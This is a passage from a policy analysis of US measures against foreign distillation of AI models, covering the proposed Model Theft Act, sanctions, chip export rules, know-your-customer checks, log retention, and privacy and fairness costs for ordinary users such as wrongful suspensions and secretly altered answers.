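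| A French start-up with an honest account trains a rival model against the provider's terms | Yes |
| An American company does the same | No, because it isn't foreign |
| A Chinese laboratory trains on logs it bought from a reseller | Unclear, because the definition refers to querying |
| A Chinese laboratory trains on the outputs of GPT-oss-20b | No, because OpenAI published that model's weights |
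| A foreign university distils a model with the provider's permission | No |

The second and third cases will strengthen the accusation of double standards. A company in an allied country could be put on the list for training on OpenAI's outputs, but Musk's xAI could not.

The government may infer the purpose of the querying from its volume, coordination, focus on particular skills, and timing relative to another model's development. Providers' own detectors use largely the same signs, which also fit some companies that evaluate models. A wrong inference would do far more harm than a mistaken account suspension, because it could put a foreign evaluation firm on a public list of attackers.

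The bill also covers resellers. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly gives entities of concern access that a model's location restrictions would deny them. It exempts services that only hide a user's location for the sake of free expression. The definition may miss a reseller in Singapore that supplies a Chinese company's local subsidiary, because Anthropic bars the subsidiary for its ownership, not its location.

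### From assessment to sanctions

Section 4 gives the State Department 180 days to assess which entities have carried out attacks or run fraudulent account networks. The department must describe their methods, any government help they received, how well different detection methods work, and the economic and security consequences. It must also plan how to involve allies. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress by day 210 and update them every year for three years. Commerce would also publish best practices and open a confidential channel for providers to report attacks.

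Just Security hopes the assessment will show how much each laboratory's models depend on distillation. The bill as introduced doesn't expressly require this information, but an accurate account of the consequences would need it.

The State Department would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of entities that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The department would need a provider's permission to publish that provider's confidential information, so the evidence against a listed company might stay secret. The bill also sets out no procedure for the company to appeal its listing. The lack of an appeal is a serious weakness, given the errors in the agencies' September advisory.

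Under the penalties in Section 5, a committee of several agencies would vote within 210 days of enactment on whether to add the identified companies to the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign parties to which Americans need a licence to export controlled goods, software and technology. The vote would also cover affiliates, defined by ownership of 50% or more. But it would consider only attacks that occurred after the State Department finished its assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the first vote could consider only 30 days of new conduct.

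Under the section, the President "may" also block a company's property. Blocking would freeze anything the company owns in the United States or that an American holds for it, and forbid Americans to deal with the company. Anyone who deliberately broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

The government already has much of this power. Commerce can add a company to the Entity List when it has specific grounds to believe that the company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. Under a 2015 executive order, the Treasury can block the property of people responsible for significant theft of trade secrets by computer. It is doubtful that a model's answers are trade secrets, and the bill would mainly change the law by no longer requiring the President to show that they are. It would also force the agencies to reach a decision.

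A company still needs chips to train a student model by distillation, and it needs more if it adds reinforcement learning. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates how far distillation can substitute for chips. It argues that the bill closes a loophole through which China gets around American chip controls by distilling models instead of training its own.

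By early December 2026 it was unclear whether the bill would become law. Just Security had reported in the spring that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, which the House passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The technology provisions described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* did not include it. In December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three other China measures for the final text, all about chips or chipmaking equipment. Neither article shows that the bill was left out, because a defence bill runs to thousands of pages and each article describes only part of it.

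If Congress doesn't pass the Model Theft Act before the new session in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the committee's unanimous vote suggests the bill has support in both parties.

### After the accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. According to Johnson, he said that the company had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models, and that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips or used such servers in Thailand. The chip allegation may be easier to act on, because export rules already restrict advanced chips and investigators can trace physical servers.

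Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual property theft, the Atlantic Council reported. He warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. The Commerce Department's export control bureau also began investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips unofficially, Singh reported in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

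Tom's Hardware reported in September that no official sanctions had followed, and by early December the United States had apparently still not sanctioned any company for distillation.

The US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data centre may also need a licence before it switches its existing chips to that use, as Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

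The rule doesn't mention distillation, but it may hurt the accused companies more than any measure aimed at distillation so far. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

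This is some of the best evidence yet that providers' own defences cause delay, but it comes from one anonymous person and doesn't show which safeguards worked. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month and claimed that a new design lets it match models several times its size.

A chip rule has one practical advantage over sanctions for distillation, because Commerce doesn't have to prove who collected a provider's answers. That also makes the rule unfair to Chinese developers that never collected any.

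### Restricting the model itself

The United States has briefly tried controlling access to models directly. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos to comply with a Commerce Department directive, then restored it on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions. The Atlantic Council describes this as a short experiment with export controls on leading models, which have advanced cyber capabilities. The government then went back to letting each company choose its customers.

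A suspension stops new collection from the model immediately, whether or not the provider can recognise a collector. But it doesn't affect answers already gathered, and a collector can turn to another provider's model. The suspension also interrupts the work of every honest customer it covers. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $120 million a day. If the suspended models had brought in a tenth of that, each day of suspension would have put about $12 million of sales at risk, although some customers would have switched to an older Claude model.

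A narrower control would require a licence only for customers with owners in certain countries. Providers would need to know who owns their customers, so the rule would depend on the kind of customer check that Commerce proposed for cloud companies but never finalised. The Atlantic Council says American rules accomplish little if Chinese laboratories can use subsidiaries outside American jurisdiction, and it wants allies to adopt similar controls.

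### Costs for cloud companies and users of Chinese models

Industry groups object that the Model Theft Act would burden cloud providers. If Commerce put Moonshot on the Entity List, cloud companies, aggregators and platforms that host models would have to check whether any customer was Moonshot or an affiliate. Asset blocking would go further and disrupt payments, hosting and licences. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts these concerns as legitimate. It recommends that the government issue general licences for ordinary low-risk dealings and give companies time to wind down contracts.

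American companies that use Chinese models could face a harder problem. Singh cites a report that Chinese models have accounted for at least 30% of weekly business use on OpenRouter, an aggregator, since February 2026. He also names Uber and Airbnb among the companies that have acknowledged using them.

The legal effect would depend on how a company uses the model. An Entity List entry restricts what Americans send to the listed company, so a business that had already downloaded Kimi K3's weights could probably keep running them. A business that paid Moonshot for API access would have to stop if the Treasury blocked Moonshot's property. Blocking might also affect the free weights, because they come with a licence from Moonshot, but this is less clear. The emergency powers law exempts the import of "information or informational materials", and courts have not settled whether a model's weights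 count.

The government could remove legal uncertainty by stating in advance that anyone may keep using model weights published before a sanction. This would protect businesses that chose a model in good faith, but it would leave the copied capability available.

### Capability that lists can't reach

Publishing weights and methods also spreads what a laboratory has learned. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in an analysis cited by Just Security, that other Chinese companies adopt capabilities extracted by a few laboratories. Sanctioning the laboratory that extracted a capability does not remove it from companies that have already adopted it. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor, who says you "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences instead.

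Supporters of sanctions argue that defences alone don't change a collector's incentives, since the collector loses so little when an attempt fails. Sanctions can't recall a published model, but they might discourage the next campaign. Defences and sanctions have different aims, so a provider would be making a mistake if it neglected its defences because it expected sanctions.

The Atlantic Council points out that companies named on government lists can reorganise, as spyware vendors have done. The bill's 50% ownership test would cover an ordinary subsidiary, but not a new company that belongs to a founder's cousin and buys access on the laboratory's behalf.

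### Whether sanctions would change behaviour

A threat of sanctions deters a company when

*p* × *D* > *G*,

where *p* is the increase in the chance of sanctions that comes from continuing to collect, *D* is the damage they would do and *G* is what the company gains from collecting. Moonshot has a lot to lose, because it was planning a Hong Kong share listing at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. If sanctions would cut that value by a fifth and collecting raised their likelihood by five percentage points, the expected loss would be $500 million. That is hundreds of times what the answers cost, but *G* also includes the value of a better or earlier model, which nobody outside the company knows.

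The definition of *p* matters most here. If the US government will sanction a company for past conduct even if the company stops, the threat gives the company no reason to stop. Just Security therefore defends giving the President discretion, because he can withhold sanctions if a laboratory closes its fraudulent accounts and makes verifiable commitments. The bill's focus on attacks after the assessment also gives companies a chance to stop. The same discretion could let the government threaten repeatedly and never act, and Just Security concedes that past American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft have been disappointing.

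Z.AI's history gives some reason for doubt. Commerce put the company, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. If the agencies' September advisory is right, Z.AI was nevertheless collecting outputs from American models by mid-2026. This isn't a fair test of deterrence, because Commerce did not offer to remove the company from the list if it refrained from distillation. But a laboratory that can't easily buy chips may have a stronger reason to save computing power by using another model's answers.

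### China's response

China's commerce ministry called the threatened sanctions "AI hegemonism" in July, arguing that they had no factual or legal basis. It promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harms Chinese interests, and in September it again threatened countermeasures without specifying them. In 2025 China answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which hurt manufacturers uninvolved in the dispute, so retaliation over distillation could also hurt companies outside the AI industry. Any estimate of the harm sanctions could cause has to include this risk, even though nobody can reliably quantify it.

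The United States and China share an interest in policing resellers. Washington wants to close the routes that hide collectors, and China's Ministry of State Security has warned Chinese citizens about resellers. Just Security recommends that Washington tell Beijing directly what the consequences of continued campaigns will be. Washington could also ask Beijing to act against resellers that trade in stolen identities and customers' logs. Beijing could agree to that without admitting wrongdoing by any Chinese laboratory, and American providers could use the price of resold access as a rough check on the results.

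## Privacy, fairness and remedies for ordinary users

Measures against collectors also affect customers who collect nothing. Suppose Marta, a freelance data analyst in Lisbon, pays $200 a month for a chatbot subscription. She rents a desk in an office where thirty people share one internet connection, and she leaves a coding agent running overnight. The table shows what she could lose under each measure.

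| Measure | What Marta loses | When she finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Control over a copy of her passport and a selfie | Immediately |
| Query monitoring | The privacy of her conversations | If she reads the privacy policy |
| Mistaken suspension | Her tools, and perhaps a client | Immediately |
| Secretly altered answers | Some of the quality she paid for | Perhaps never |
| Warnings shared with other firms or the state | Access to other providers | When another provider refuses her, perhaps without a reason |

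### Handing over a passport

Users can change a leaked password but not their face, and a leaked passport image stays useful to fraudsters for years. Observer's opinion article *KYC’s Insider Problem and the Case for Confidential A.I* (2026) argues that insiders and outside vendors now pose a greater risk to identity records than anonymous hackers do. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside support company. Users had submitted the documents to appeal decisions about their age, so even an appeal process can create a new collection of identity documents to steal.

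*Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* (Arlazarov, 2026) concludes that outside companies should receive and store less identity data. Arlazarov heads a company that sells document-scanning software, so he has a commercial interest in how firms check identity, but the advice is sound.

The selfie adds another risk. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists facial geometry templates (measurements of a face) among the data the company may collect. Illinois law requires a company to get written consent before collecting such data and lets people sue for $1,000 or more if it doesn't.

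Marta also can no longer ask questions anonymously. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if an AI company can link conversations to an identity, a court can force it to disclose both. The law firm concludes that the only lasting protection is a system that cannot link the two. People asking about an illness, an abusive partner or an unpopular political cause have the most to lose.

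Some people can't pass the identity check at all. Anthropic accepts only physical government documents with a photo, and rejects mobile driving licences and temporary paper IDs. This excludes refugees with temporary papers and people waiting for replacement passports. People in barred regions can't get legitimate access even with valid documents. Some will turn to proxy resellers, which may keep their conversations and sell them to the collectors the rules are meant to stop.

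### Cato's case against broad checks

In November 2026 the Cato Institute identified eight premises behind know-your-customer (KYC) duties and argued that they do not hold for AI. Its hypothetical example concerns hacking, not distillation. A law requires "Lab Y" to monitor customers who do cyber-related work, so the lab asks "Company X" how many accounts it wants, what share of them will do such work and what the tasks are. The lab then keeps the company's logs for at least 30 days.

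The table lists the premises of the argument for a narrow check on customers who want large volumes of a provider's most valuable outputs, along with Cato's objections and the best reply.

| Premise | Cato's objection | Reply for a narrow check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People are generally free to do business and decide what records to keep | None, since this is the starting point | Most customers keep this freedom |
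| 2. Some transactions carry a higher risk | "Cyber-related" has no clear boundary, so a duty would cover routine work | Volume and choice of model are easy to measure |
| 3. Other remedies are missing or inadequate | Governments haven't properly tested stronger penalties, enforcement and security practices first | Penalties have little effect on collectors abroad, and providers have already tried closing accounts |
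| 4. Knowing more about customers makes timely enforcement possible | Banks gather a lot of detail with little to show for it | A provider can refuse a known rival immediately |
| 5. Someone can tell exactly when a customer does the risky thing | A hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang may send the same prompt | The check only has to make accounts harder to replace |
| 6. Nobody collects unnecessary data or misuses it | The logs would show attackers which firms have which weaknesses | Ask for identity, ownership and a one-line purpose, then delete what is no longer needed |
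| 7. Detection leads to enforcement | Foreign offenders can ignore American subpoenas | Closing an account doesn't require a subpoena |
| 8. Enforcement serves the public | Agencies may pursue start-ups and strengthen the largest companies | Exempt small developers and low-volume customers |

Cato's objection to the fifth premise is the hardest to answer. Cato expects honest firms to tell the truth and bad actors to lie, so the check would sort customers by candour more than by criminality. The objection also applies to narrow checks, because a collector can rent an identity as easily for a high-volume account as for a basic one. It can be answered only if replacing a verified account costs a collector much more than verification costs an honest customer.

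Cato also warns that logging will discourage legitimate questions. Security researchers, academics and journalists ask how attacks work so they can defend against them, and some will stop asking or move to foreign or open models if they expect the government to review their queries. US law requires banks to keep certain records for five years, and Cato expects regulators to want something similar for AI logs.

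Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) checks base their case on the harm done by collectors of model outputs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* recommends KYC. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies probably can't close the gaps in enforcement alone, and suggests assessing sanctions under a 2022 US law on intellectual property theft.

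Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checks on customers who rent the computing power needed for leading models. These checks can be narrow because few customers need that much. Distillation has no equally clear threshold, since a thousand good reasoning traces can be enough. A narrow check can therefore slow a large campaign without burdening ordinary users, but it will miss small collections.

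### How long providers keep conversations

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it. The logs may include prompts and answers. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI discards their content after processing each request. OpenAI can withdraw this option for particular models and customers after written notice. It may then keep content flagged by its classifiers and have staff read it.

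Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for text from customers' use of its Fable and Mythos models, including use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic then deletes the text unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that this rule overrode earlier zero-data-retention agreements. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, Anthropic says only a limited group of approved reviewers can see flagged data, using tools that block downloads and record every access.

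CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal after businesses objected, but the reversal was only partial. In late November, the 30-day minimum retention period was still the default, and Anthropic offered zero data retention on Fable models to eligible organisations for a limited time.

Marta's subscription doesn't qualify for any of these exceptions. When ChatGPT users turned off their chat history, OpenAI still stored their conversations for 30 days, according to the privacy site Stealth Cloud. Under consumer terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train on them.

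A company may also have to keep data longer than it promised. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in the *New York Times*' copyright suit. The order stayed in force until September. It didn't affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

### Why monitoring conflicts with zero retention

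A provider that discards each conversation immediately can check only one request at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detecting sophisticated misuse requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed a compromise. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business stores its own logs under its own encryption keys, Anthropic's software scans them, and any warnings go to the business. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software examines related conversations and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem. The customer can choose to share the text to support an appeal.

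These designs are better suited to catching a bank's rogue employee than a distillation campaign. Anthropic's examples of what its software looks for are stolen credentials and work on cyber or biological weapons. If the customer is the one collecting outputs for distillation, Anthropic's system sends the warnings to that customer. A campaign spread over hundreds of customers is also hard to detect when each customer holds its own logs, unless the provider can combine the warnings. The loss in detection may be small if providers offer these designs only to large businesses they have already checked.

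That restriction makes privacy depend on bargaining power. Anthropic consulted more than 100 organisations, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, but Marta had no comparable opportunity. An online essay, *I want the deal that the US government got*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it cannot see the prompts the US defence department sends to Claude, and calls for the public to get the same deal.

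### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects Marta's data even if the provider is American. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026) calls the law fundamentally incompatible with how developers build large models. That criticism applies more to training on scraped data than to account monitoring, which resembles the fraud checks that European regulators have dealt with for years.

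The provider first needs a lawful basis for the monitoring. Marta's contract probably isn't enough, because the provider can answer her questions without searching them for signs of collection. The provider would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, which requires it to show that the interest is real, that the monitoring is necessary, and that Marta's rights don't outweigh the interest. Protecting a costly product from people who break its terms should count as a real interest.

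Necessity is harder to show. If the provider could find the same suspicious accounts through billing counts and shared payment cards, it shouldn't start by reading everyone's text. The related principle of data minimisation limits the provider to the data it needs, and the provider must also say what the data is for. Anthropic justifies its 30-day rule mainly by citing hacking and other serious misuse. If a provider keeps Marta's medical questions to protect its lead over competitors, she has a stronger case that her privacy should come first.

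Selfie checks face a stricter rule because a facial template that identifies someone is specially protected, unlike an ordinary photograph. The provider can't rely on a legitimate interest to use one, so it would normally need Marta's explicit consent. She can't consent freely if refusing means losing a service she depends on, so the provider should offer another way to verify, such as a video call with a staff member.

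The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect someone. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud, because the human review had been little more than symbolic. The EU's highest court ruled the same year that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

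A reviewer who approves every suspension in ten seconds therefore gives a provider little legal protection. OpenAI doesn't let staff override a failed identity check, which could also bring it under the rule on automated decisions if a customer lost their livelihood as a result. But unapproved customers keep their existing access, so the effect may not be serious enough for the rule to apply.

### What American law leaves open

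The United States has no general federal privacy law. Some states give residents rights to see or delete their data, usually with exceptions for security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company breaks its privacy promises, but companies can choose to promise little. The New York City Bar Association notes that privacy policies also affect whether people can expect their chats to stay out of court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a judge held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities.

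The Constitution limits government searches, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in their bank's records. In *People vs AI*, Gilmore (2025) argues that the government imposed know-your-customer rules on banks largely to get around the constitutional limit on searches. That is one activist's account, but whatever the government's motive, a legal duty to identify AI users would create records that investigators could demand. Cato adds that banking law lets the Treasury designate institutions as government agents, and fears that broad customer checks would quietly give AI companies a similar role.

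The duty to remove unrelated personal details from shared cyber threat information might not help Marta, because her office's network address could itself be the threat information.

A legal duty to verify identity would also raise free-speech questions that a company's own policy does not. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Requiring people to identify themselves before asking a chatbot about politics would burden them in a similar way. But in 2025 the court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. A duty limited to high-volume commercial access would therefore be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one covering everyone.

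### Paying for one model and getting another

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to alter the answers they give to users suspected of collecting outputs to copy a model, without telling those users. A customer wrongly suspected could get worse answers than they paid for and, as The Next Web points out, have no way to know.

Under FTC policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably about something that matters to the purchase. Selling Marta the provider's newest model and secretly sending her answers from an older one probably meets that test. Giving her shallower reasoning is a less clear case, because providers rarely promise a fixed amount. A change of style that doesn't affect accuracy may not matter enough to count as deceptive.

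In 2014 the FTC brought a similar case against AT&T for slowing the connections of customers who had bought "unlimited" data and used a lot of it. AT&T had a plausible reason, the strain on its network, but the FTC said the company hadn't properly told customers. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019. An AI provider could argue that protecting its model requires secrecy, and the agencies' advisory would help it show good faith, but it would still have to comply with consumer law.

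Marta might also sue for breach of contract. The claim is strongest on an API, where the provider bills for a named model. A subscription may let the provider choose the model or change the service, which weakens the claim. EU rules on digital services require a service to match its description and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect. They generally put the burden of proof on the seller. But these rules protect consumers, and Marta may not count as one because she uses the subscription for work.

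A customer's loss from altered answers would often be too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose the provider secretly alters answers for the 9,990 innocent accounts in the earlier example, and each customer loses half the value of a $200 monthly subscription. Together they lose about $1 million a month, but each loses only $100. OpenAI's terms for American consumers also require most disputes to go to individual arbitration, which makes it harder for customers to sue together. A regulator is more likely than a customer to bring such a case.

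Marta would also have trouble proving that her answers were altered. A collector can check by comparing answers from two accounts, but Marta has no reason to try this. If she did suspect something and sent a hundred test questions, she would look even more like a collector.

A provider could reduce the legal risk by disclosing the practice in general terms and refunding customers it wrongly suspects. For example, its sales page could state that accounts showing signs of unauthorised distillation may get weaker answers. Collectors would learn little from this that the agencies haven't already made public, and they wouldn't learn which accounts are affected. But a wrongly suspected customer still wouldn't know that their own answers were worse, so a general disclosure doesn't justify making anyone's answers less accurate on weak evidence.

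### Wrongful suspensions

No provider appears to have published how many people it has wrongly suspended for suspected distillation. On its help page, Anthropic offers an appeal form and says its staff will investigate, but doesn't give a deadline, a standard of proof or a success rate. The complaints from holders of Chinese and Russian passports don't show how often bans are mistaken.

Researchers are among the users most at risk of being wrongly flagged, because some distil openly and with permission. CNAS (2026) notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open Olmo 3 model, and that OpenAI offers distillation tools to businesses. Companies that evaluate models and people who run agents overnight also produce traffic that resembles bulk collection of outputs.

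A user can also look suspicious because of what someone else does. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that used about five million network addresses to gather data, probably for AI training. If a collector spread the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax over those addresses, each address would send fewer than three on average. Many of the addresses would belong to households that might also be paying customers. Blocking an address may cut off a family whose router was hijacked, or all thirty people in Marta's office. Anthropic also reports thefts of business customers' credentials, and a provider could suspend the victim for what the thief did.

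Mistaken reports do more harm when providers share warnings. If three companies act on the same one, a wrongly flagged user loses access to all three companies' models at once, and winning an appeal at one company won't restore the other two accounts. Shared warnings should expire after a few months, and a company that sends a mistaken warning should have to withdraw it from every recipient. American credit-reporting law requires agencies to investigate disputed entries, usually within 30 days. Providers could adopt the same deadline, although it is too slow for someone who needs the service for work.

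### A design that does less harm

A provider can reduce most of these harms by giving up some protection against collectors.

| Change | What ordinary users gain | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity only above a risk threshold | Most never send a passport | Collection spread thinly over many accounts escapes the check |
| Store identities and conversations separately | One break-in doesn't link a name to a chat | Investigations take longer |
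| Delete unflagged text after seven days | There is less to steal or subpoena | Evidence against slow collectors |
| Analyse counts and group patterns before text | Staff and software read fewer conversations | Clues that appear only in the wording |
| Accept a credential that proves one fact | The provider never sees the document | The ability to compare names with government lists |
| Notify users of restrictions | They can object or switch provider | Collectors learn that the provider has noticed them |
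| Offer human review and appeal | They can get mistakes corrected | Staff time, and more answers to collectors who appeal |

Separate storage helps most against thieves and dishonest employees. It offers little protection from a court order if the provider can still reconnect the two sets of records, so the provider should delete the link once it no longer needs it.

Short retention barely limits a provider's ability to investigate a large campaign. If the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba came at a steady pace, a seven-day archive would have contained about 4.8 million of them at any time, more than enough to study. If someone spread the 59,000 queries behind s1 over a year, the archive would hold only about 1,100. A provider can keep flagged text longer, but it should limit that period too. It should also accept that deleting old answers will weaken later watermark tests.

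Storing embeddings, the lists of numbers some detectors use to represent text, instead of the text protects privacy less than it seems to. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings. A provider should delete embeddings as quickly as the text and keep only aggregate statistics, such as requests per hour or the share of traffic on each subject.

A one-fact credential lets Marta prove something about herself without showing her passport. A government or bank checks her documents once and places a digitally signed credential on her phone. When the provider asks whether she lives in a supported country, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that the answer is yes, without her name or address. To stop one person from opening hundreds of accounts, the phone can also send a code

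n = H(s, d),

where s is a secret tied to her credential, d is the provider's name and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Marta always produces the same code for one provider, so it can spot a second account, but her codes for two providers don't match, so they can't use them to track her together. This also makes it harder for them to warn one another about a real collector. The credential doesn't prevent someone from renting out their identity either.

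EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which could make such credentials common. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, so its customers could not benefit unless it changed that policy.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, describes secure processors and other tools, some still unfinished, that let outsiders verify how a service handles data. The talk lists appeals among the open problems. If nobody at the provider can read a conversation, a wrongly accused customer may have to give up some privacy to prove their innocence.

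A suspension notice should state the general reason, such as links to other accounts, without revealing the exact signal. Someone other than the person who approved the suspension should review it and be able to reverse it. The provider should answer appeals within a few days. If Marta earns $300 a day and can't work without the service, a ten-day wait would cost her $3,000, fifteen times her monthly fee.

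Temporary access during an appeal would limit that loss, but collectors can appeal too. If all 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February accusation received 50 exchanges a day for a week, they would get 8.4 million exchanges, more than half the number in the original campaign. The provider should therefore limit temporary access to an older model whose answers it can accept being copied. Marta could then keep working, though more slowly, while someone reviews her case.
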